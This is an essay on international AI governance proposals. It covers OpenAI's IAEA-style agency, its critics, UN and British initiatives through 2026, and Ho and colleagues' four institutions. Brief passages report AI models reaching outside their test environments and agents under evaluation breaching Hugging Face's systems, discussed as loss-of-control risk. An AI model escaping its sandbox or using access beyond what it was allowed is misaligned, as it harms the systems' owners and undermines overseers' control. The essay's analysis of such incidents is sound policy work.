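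There is a good case for this order. Companies can find out which tests work before a law fixes them in place, and a country with experienced inspectors has expertise to offer an international body. But OpenAI did not say what would prompt the move from one step to the next. The process could stall between the first and second steps because, if voluntary audits go well, some politicians will conclude that the law should require them and others that no law is necessary.

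"Governance of superintelligence" also explains why OpenAI did not want to stop the development of superintelligence. It argues that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, and the number of builders is rising, so stopping it would take something like "a global surveillance regime" that might still fail. This argument also counts against the proposed agency. If costs keep falling, smaller and smaller projects will cross any fixed capability threshold, and the inspectors will have to find them all. Their task would still be easier than enforcing a ban, because developers have less reason to hide a project that may continue under inspection.

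### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Critics attacked the IAEA comparison within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023), two security researchers writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that inspectors of AI projects would have nothing comparable to nuclear materials to look for. They wrote that a country cannot build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that routine inspections can detect. AI, by contrast, is essentially software that developers increasingly design for mass use, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain.

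This objection is correct about finished models. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied to a thousand places within a day, and seals and cameras cannot show how many copies exist.

Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and that hypothetical dangers were distracting people from documented ones. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have since disclosed cases in which their models reached outside their test environments. Models acting outside the limits set for them are therefore no longer hypothetical, though these incidents are far less serious than extinction.

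As an alternative, Afina and Lewis suggested a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. They also wanted an international agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, perhaps within the International Telecommunication Union. Their plan for staged launches is closer to OpenAI's proposal than their headline suggests, because OpenAI's agency could also stage launches through its power over "degrees of deployment". The larger difference is that their international agency would inform governments and support negotiations, while OpenAI's would carry out inspections.

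Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, made a more political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). He argued that states built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, but that nobody had yet established a credible path to catastrophe for AI. He thought states would not act together until they agreed on the danger. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the same criticism and adds that private companies dominate AI.

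The role of companies matters because the nuclear system rests on a bargain between states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers promised in return to disarm eventually. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) notes that governments have tightly controlled nuclear weapons but often let private industry lead in AI. He also points out that the treaty took about 25 years from the appearance of nuclear weapons to be negotiated and put into effect. OpenAI's leaders thought superintelligence might be ten years away.

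Private ownership helps an inspectorate in one way, because a government can order a company to admit inspectors much more easily than it can order another government to do so. OpenAI's second step is roughly this kind of order. Getting countries to agree would be harder. A country without a leading AI company would want something in return for accepting the rules, and OpenAI offered such countries a vague democratic say but no technology. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying.

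The IAEA offers technology because its founders told it to promote nuclear energy as well as police it. The offer makes joining more attractive, but it can also undermine the policing. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) cites research by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, that links peaceful nuclear assistance to weapons programmes. An AI agency that gave out chips and models to attract members might have the same problem. It could instead offer finished services, such as medical tools that run on someone else's servers, although countries may well resent the dependence.

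Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, made the opposite objection to the analogy in June 2023. If the people warning about AI were right and tried to fix the problem with an IAEA-style agency, he wrote, "then we're already doomed". He thought the IAEA was too weak, because North Korea had built a bomb despite it, and the world might not survive a similar failure with superintelligence. I don't think the proposal has a good answer to this, since it lists powers to inspect and restrict but no penalty for refusing.

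Two years later, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so comparing it to nuclear technology makes people expect too much of international efforts to control the spread of models.

### Counting chips and electricity

OpenAI's leaders had anticipated the complaint that software is hard to count. They proposed tracking compute and energy use, which they said "could go a long way". McNamara says governments can track the chips used to train AI models much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

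A hundred thousand chips that each draw a kilowatt, including cooling, need 100 megawatts. That is about as much as 80,000 American homes use, so an electricity company will notice the demand.

Still, an inspector cannot tell from an electricity meter whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The method is also much better for finding out who is making a powerful model than who has one, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Monitoring the largest data centres also cannot recover weights that have leaked.

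So the critics and OpenAI were partly talking about different stages. Inspectors can plausibly monitor training, but they can't recall model weights that have left the developer's control. The agency would therefore have to act before that happens, and setting security levels, which comes almost last on OpenAI's list, may be its most important power.

### The charge of self-interest

Some observers doubted that a company should design its own regulator. International Business Times quoted several who had watched Altman's Senate hearing. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at UCLA, found it disheartening that Congress was letting chief executives choose "the terms that are most favorable to them". Ravit Dotan, who leads an AI ethics lab at the University of Pittsburgh, reported a worry among smaller AI companies that regulation might only work for bigger ones. OpenAI's exemption for weaker models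 would partly address that worry, but a small company that reached the threshold would face the same audits as a rich one.

The charge became more specific on 20 June 2023, when TIME published documents from the European Commission. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had been trying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring world capitals to call for global regulation. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to AI whose text or images could pass as human work.

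The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment and instead gave makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summed up the company's message as "trust us to self-regulate". It is hard to know how much OpenAI's paper contributed, because Microsoft and Google were lobbying for much the same thing.

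OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it had commented on the draft current at the time. It said that the Act had changed a great deal since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also told TIME that OpenAI had supported the separate category for foundation models.

OpenAI's positions in the two documents were consistent. It wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before it proposed the inspectorate, and in both it held that existing models needed light rules. In May 2023 it added that future models would need strict ones. Many people with no commercial interest in the matter believed the same thing, but it was also the position that restricted the company least. OpenAI resisted rules that would have applied immediately to its own products and invited rules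 that would have applied later, to systems that nobody had. A better test of its sincerity is what it said about binding rules once its models became much stronger.

### What Altman asked for later

Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's own plan put national rules first, although a company can consistently support international inspections and oppose national licensing.

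Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate the work, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Coordination is a weaker task than the inspection OpenAI had proposed. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reports that he also warned against concentrating the technology in one company or country, which is in tension with the joint project he had suggested in 2023.

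By September OpenAI wanted a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Its standards would cover frontier AI and AI that improves itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told the council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Unlike a universal agency, a coalition can start with only the countries that want to join, but the United States, which OpenAI wanted as leader, was unwilling. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported the executives' appeal alongside President Trump's statement that the United States "rejects" a global approach.

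### How far along the path

By December 2026, companies had taken OpenAI's first step, at least on paper. Some governments had taken parts of the second, and nobody had taken the third.

The main evidence for the first step is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Brockman signed for OpenAI alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the wording of their promise to set up four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

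These external audits are much weaker than the ones OpenAI proposed in 2023. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a company with lax controls that work as designed could pass. Under the 2023 proposal, an international authority would have tested projects against safety standards and could have restricted deployment if they failed.

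The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

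The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's second step. They did not agree on how soon this should happen. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

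American law has moved a little further than the accord. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). OpenAI called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). Giving access was voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If so, the United States has already used the strongest power on OpenAI's list, restricting deployment, without publishing the threshold at which it would do so.

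The European Union has come closer to the second step OpenAI imagined. Its AI Act, which OpenAI lobbied over, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and keep them secure.

Three proposals in Congress would do something similar, although none had become law by early December. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of requirement Altman opposed in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This would make the speed limit proposed in 2023 a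 national rule, and it would have the same problem with units.

Altman had gone back to the larger designs by October. He told OpenAI staff that he saw three routes, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in The Information. The leading laboratories could merge, one company could get far enough ahead to stop everyone else, or the world could create a regulator like the IAEA. He preferred the regulator and rejected the single dominant company. He also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree.

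In November he and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The 2023 cap would have limited growth in a given period, whether or not the safeguards were ready. The new version makes each increase depend on the safeguards, which seems better, but someone has to judge when they are good enough. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning an industry standards body that might do this. Huxiu reports that in October they were still arguing over whether it should test models itself or leave the testing to others.

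## The endorsements by the UN Secretary-General and the British government

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar three weeks earlier. Newspapers reported that month that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted a regulator of that kind in Britain, and perhaps a laboratory like CERN.

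Guterres had no power to create an agency, and Sunak never mentioned one in his main official statements that month. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, and Britain had an institute that tests AI models with the companies' consent, but none of the three can inspect a company that refuses.

### What Guterres endorsed

Guterres made his remark on 12 June at a press briefing on misinformation on digital platforms. The UN published his prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), in which he calls the alarm bells over generative AI "deafening" but warns that they must not distract from the damage digital platforms already do. He does not mention an agency in that text. The idea came up in the rest of the briefing, so the wording of his remark comes from news reports.

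China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reports Guterres's remarks fairly fully. He first said that he intended to create a high-level advisory body to prepare possible initiatives. He then said he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but presented no plan for one.

Guterres liked the IAEA because it was based on knowledge and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited", according to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*. He also said that norms for AI could be outdated a day after they were set, so the world needed a constant process for producing soft law, meaning norms and codes of conduct that aren't legally binding. These two wishes don't fit together very well. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear plants because governments have signed binding agreements, whereas an agency overseeing voluntary codes would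 be closer to the advisory body that Marcus and Reuel had described in April.

Guterres said of the agency, "Only member states can create it, not the Secretariat," according to *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, a Reuters report carried by The New Arab. The Secretariat is the UN's staff, which he heads. The IAEA has its own founding treaty, which came into force in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. The UN General Assembly can set up a body much faster, by a vote, but it cannot give that body the right to enter anyone's data centre. A Secretary-General who wants quick results therefore has to settle for a weak institution, at least at first.

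On 18 July Guterres returned to the subject at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, held at Britain's request. The verbatim record lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the participants. This time the UN published Guterres's endorsement in full, as *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He welcomed calls from "some Member States", which he did not name, for a new UN entity inspired by models such as the IAEA, the ICAO or the IPCC.

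Those bodies have very different powers. The IAEA inspects facilities, ICAO audits governments, and the IPCC summarises published research. Supporters of data centre inspections and supporters of an annual report could therefore both have thought that the Secretary-General agreed with them.

Guterres was more specific about the entity's mandate. It would help countries get the most out of AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". A body like the IPCC could not do the last of these. But governments would still have to agree on the mechanisms, which is the difficult part, and Guterres did not suggest what would trigger the monitoring.

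He also told the council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Critics of OpenAI's proposal had used much the same facts to argue against the IAEA as a model. But in September Guterres told the General Assembly that world leaders should quickly consider an organisation like the IAEA, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

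### What Sunak took to Washington

Sunak's proposal is less clear, because the press described something much bigger than his government announced. On 31 May the Guardian reported that he would tell President Biden the following week that Britain should become a global hub for developing international AI regulation, though a hub could be little more than a place to hold meetings. News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, has a copy of the report.

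Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* described talks about a research hub and a regulator, both based in Britain and inspired by the IAEA and CERN. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, thought the two models complemented each other. In his view, the CERN model would provide a "very controlled environment" for development, but a regulator would also be necessary. An unnamed ally of Sunak was more cautious and told the Financial Times that the first job was to agree on a joint approach.

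In the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, the analyst Diana Villiers Negroponte described a three-pronged "grand plan". If the briefings were right, Sunak wanted a summit in the autumn, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN.

His government's own words were much more modest. On 7 June, Downing Street announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. It added that Sunak would stress to Biden the importance of allies and companies developing "an international framework" for safe AI, which could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a short statement of principles. The announcement did not mention an agency or a laboratory.

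Biden responded publicly by supporting the summit. The White House's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), issued on 8 June, welcomed Sunak's plan for it and committed the United States to attend "at a high level". The two governments said the summit would explore safety measures "to evaluate and monitor risks from AI". Negroponte had expected a warm reception for all three parts of the grand plan, but the declaration's passage on AI covers only the summit.

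At his joint news conference with Sunak that day, Biden said he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall" by bringing together a group of nations and preparing a proposal (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden, 2023). He did not say what the nations should propose, but he wanted watermarks on everything AI produces.

A reporter asked Sunak why countries would do better at regulating AI than they had at dealing with climate change. He answered by praising COP, the annual UN climate conference, where governments negotiate, share research and raise money. COP was an odd example because he was supposedly in Washington to promote an IAEA for AI, and COP, unlike the IAEA, has no inspectors. He used the same example again four days later.

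On 12 June, the same day as Guterres's remark, Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Of his official statements that month, this comes closest to an offer to host a regulator. Reuters reported the same day that he supported the idea of an IAEA-like body, which fits the briefings better than the speech.

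Britain had its own reasons for wanting to host the regulator. As Negroponte points out, Brexit had left it outside the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. A new institution in London would have given it a place in the discussion. This helps explain why the proposal was clearer about the regulator's location than about its powers, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

The London speech did include one firm promise, an agreement by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Under that wording, a company could keep the promise by giving priority access to a model it had already released. Still, the agreement led more directly to a working institution than any other part of Sunak's June plans.

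### The same day in October

On 26 October 2023, Sunak and Guterres each announced a group of experts.

Sunak spoke in London a week before the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he now took the IPCC as his model instead of the IAEA. He proposed a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. Fortune (2023) had described the plan from draft documents a week before the speech. The panel would report every year and summarise existing research without doing any of its own.

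Sunak also announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute to test models. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*, he would not "rush to regulate", but he thought countries should not leave private firms "marking their own homework". In other words, he wanted governments to check the companies' work before deciding whether to pass laws about it. This position is coherent as long as the companies give governments access to that work.

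In New York, Guterres launched the advisory body he had promised in June (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. He asked them for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, on risks, and on ways to use AI for development. He spoke warmly about what AI could do for poorer countries and said he would not enter into "a host of doomsday scenarios".

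### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had drawn criticism at home for inviting China, and had replied that any serious strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power.

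The Bletchley declaration created no institution and was not binding. Its main value was that governments which agreed on little else had signed the same description of the danger. Stewart, the non-proliferation specialist who criticised the IAEA model in 2023, had argued that states would not act together until they agreed on the threat, and the declaration was a start towards that agreement.

On the second day, leading companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. This agreement was also voluntary.

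Britain set up the new AI Safety Institute to do the testing. It grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million of funding, and its founders said it was not a regulator. When a company agrees to share a model, the institute's researchers test how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the company and the government, and publish some of them.

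The institute's researchers have none of an IAEA inspector's legal rights and see only the models that companies choose to show them. If a company trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use, the researchers may never hear of it. If they find something alarming in a model, they can warn people, but they can't delay its release.

On the other hand, the institute existed within months, whereas a treaty would have taken years. It could pay for technical staff, and companies had some reason to cooperate, because government experts can find faults that a company's own testers have missed. In spring 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, which the White House (2024) counted among the achievements of the Atlantic Declaration. Later that year the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and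 OpenAI before their release. Other countries founded their own institutes, and the institutes formed a network.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mandate to focus on crime and national security. The change gave the institute no new power over companies.

Opinions of the summit depended a good deal on people's expectations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, admitted that the British hadn't come close to solving every policy problem. But he called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023). The Royal Academy of Engineering had welcomed the summit and the institute in advance, and had asked the government to deal with AI's short-term risks as well as its longer-term ones.

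Other observers were less enthusiastic. In GZERO Media (2023), one commentator credited Downing Street with "a great event", and another pointed out that Sunak, who was far behind in the polls, needed a success to show voters. The article also noted that Biden's executive order on AI gave people more to study than the summit did. The order, which the US government issued on its own two days before the summit opened, was the strongest rule of that week and required companies to report on their largest training runs.

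The London-based Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* was mostly favourable, but said that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership, and might not do so again. That was a fair warning. The draft plan in October 2023 called for follow-up meetings every six months. The next summit, in Seoul, came after six months, but Paris took another nine and New Delhi another twelve. In Paris, Britain itself refused to sign the final statement, partly because it found the text too vague about global governance.

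### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's expert panel became the International AI Safety Report. The countries at Bletchley asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel.

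Like the IPCC, Bengio's report summarises published research without telling governments what to do. It leaves out the IPCC's slowest step, line-by-line approval by governments. Nominees to Bengio's advisory panel could comment, but the writers decided what went in, so they could finish a full report in a little over a year. However, a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it more easily because its delegates never approved the wording.

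The subject was also narrower than the IPCC's. Bengio's team wrote about what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. Where the experts disagreed, as they did about the chance of losing control of AI, they described the disagreement.

The 2025 report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If officials act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for solid evidence, AI may already have caused harm. This dilemma weakens Sunak's case for understanding AI before regulating it. A scientific report can shorten the wait for evidence, but governments still have to decide how much they need before acting.

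### The UN advisory body decides against an agency

Guterres's advisory body published its interim report in December 2023. Its members discussed what international governance should do before discussing which institution should do it. They listed seven functions, roughly from easiest to hardest. Regular scientific assessment of AI came first, followed by work such as making national rules compatible and developing common standards. Monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses came near the end, and holding countries to binding norms came last. The members did not rule out a future need for the hardest functions.

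Ranking the functions by difficulty was a sensible way to avoid an argument over whether AI is more like nuclear power or aviation. Predictably, it also let governments start with the easiest functions and stop whenever they liked.

The final report, published in September 2024, contained seven recommendations. The best known were an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The others included a fund for countries that lacked computing power and skills, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisory body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage. It wrote that governments might have to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

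The body that Guterres had set up to examine the options kept his IAEA-like agency as a possibility for later. That decision is easy to defend, because in 2024 governments did not agree on what an inspector should look for, and an agency founded on a vague treaty might have spent years failing in public. But the advisory body didn't say how serious the risks had to become before the agency was created, or who would judge. The 2023 designs had a similar gap, since they lacked a clear trigger for bringing companies under an agency.

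Later that month, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a UN summit and committed themselves to the panel and the dialogue. Although these were the two easiest recommendations, the General Assembly took almost a year to agree on the terms, which it set out in a resolution in August 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the resolution as creating two new mechanisms for international cooperation.

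### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom Guterres picked from more than 2,600 candidates. He announced in the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres) that he had submitted their names to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the list over the objections of the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. The members come from every region and serve independently of governments and companies.

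The panel's powers are limited to publishing an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It has no right to see a company's models or records. The resolution also limits it to civilian AI, which excludes the military programmes that an arms-control inspector would most want to visit.

The panel has been fast, though, publishing its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after it first met on 3 March. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven fields the report covers, from AI science and security to the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also said that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on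 it, a problem very like the evidence dilemma.

Bengio leads both the UN report and the International AI Safety Report, so the two inevitably overlap. The UN report covers much more ground, and a body with 193 member countries backs it, which should matter to governments that had no nominee on the earlier report. It is less obvious whether two annual surveys of the same research are worth the effort.

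*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, argued for a panel of this kind. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He argues that governments need science that takes account of political realities, and scientists need enough freedom to be credible. He writes that climate and biodiversity institutions helped bring about collective action when they got that balance right. Climate is a real precedent, as governments signed the UN climate convention two years after the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. But the convention gave nobody the authority to inspect power stations or punish countries for their emissions, so it is a better precedent for a treaty than for an inspectorate.

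*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel, in an apparent attempt to be neutral, defined AI in its report in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. Eryk Salvaggio concedes that one line on page 38 correctly names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The wording matters because definitions from reports like this tend to end up in laws, and regulators have to know whom they are regulating.

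Governments heard the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

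The programme, which the United Nations (2026) published in June, had four themes: safety, the opportunities of AI, human rights, and the divide between countries that have AI and countries that don't. The recurring topics in the co-chairs' summary were that divide, skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. This is useful evidence about what a universal AI agency would look like if its members designed it. Most countries have no company that could build a dangerous frontier model, and they reasonably care more about getting access to the technology than about inspecting someone else's data centre. They might agree to an inspectorate as part of a bargain, as most countries did with nuclear power, but they are unlikely to ask for one first.

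In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single subject, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that stopping this incident does not ensure that people will keep control of more capable systems, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. This is close to what the advisory body said in 2024, that governments might need a stronger institution if the risks grew more serious.

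Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when the panel's report came out in July, according to the United Nations (2026). Fudan University notes that the next session of the Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends before then, on 31 December 2026.

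## The four institutions proposed by Ho and colleagues

In July 2023, five months before the UN advisory body's interim report, Ho and ten colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Like the report, the paper starts from functions rather than institutions. It describes four possible institutions and explains at some length why each might fail.

Three of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto did contract work for it. The rest were mostly university researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who now leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, both versions of an institution he helped to design.

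### Eight functions and four objectives

In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Ho (2023) summarises the method as three questions: which benefits and risks countries need to manage together, what functions that requires, and which organisations could best perform them. Ho accepts that analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology can be a useful start, but warns that AI will be unlike all of them.

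There are three reasons to do this internationally. If a company releases a model that helps people make chemical weapons, strict laws in the country next door give little protection. Governments also hesitate to regulate when they think a rival won't. And many of the societies that could gain most from AI lack the computing power, skills or internet connections to use it.

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform. The first four in the table below concern research and the spread of technology, and the other four concern rules. They then ask whether each function would serve four objectives, and assign it to one of their institutions. In simplified form, their table looks like this:

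| Function | Spread useful technology | Harmonise regulation | Make AI safe | Manage geopolitical risks | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on benefits and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Give access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
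| Set safety standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Help countries apply standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips and models | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Of the 32 combinations, nine get a "yes" and eight a "maybe". Safety research gets only a "maybe", even for making AI safe. The research is useful, but companies already do some of it, and an international effort helps only if it speeds up the work or spreads the results more widely.

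Ho and colleagues give monitoring and input controls a firm "yes" only for managing geopolitical risks. They seem to want inspectors mainly because governments racing each other have a reason to cheat. If countries only needed to learn good practice, standards and technical help might be enough.

Ho and colleagues call the four institutions "idealized models" and say they do not claim that their grouping is the most promising. They note that existing organisations could take on the roles, and that one body could take on several. They call the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair, since people who summarise research could also commission it. A good objection to the paper therefore has to show that one of the eight functions is useless or that no international body could perform it, not just that another arrangement of the functions would work better.

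### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission would bring experts together to assess the evidence on advanced AI and publish what they could agree on. Its work would include studying dangerous capabilities, but also the use of AI in poorer countries and the effects of regulation on innovation. Some risks may need action before anyone has seen the harm, and governments are more likely to act together if they agree on what is coming.

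The main precedent is the IPCC, along with similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. The Commission's biggest problem was that far less research existed on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. It might therefore have to help create the field it was supposed to summarise, by holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a common framework of terms, as the biodiversity panel had done.

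Thin evidence also makes politicisation worse. An AI expert who plays down a risk to suit a government is much harder to contradict than a government's IPCC nominee who misstates the climate record, because climate science is a large, settled discipline. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between scientists and policymakers. They would also like broad geographic representation, but admit it may make agreement harder.

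Ho and colleagues consider the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but think a broadly representative Commission may not be able to build consensus. They suggest that less formal panels might suit such a fast-moving subject better.

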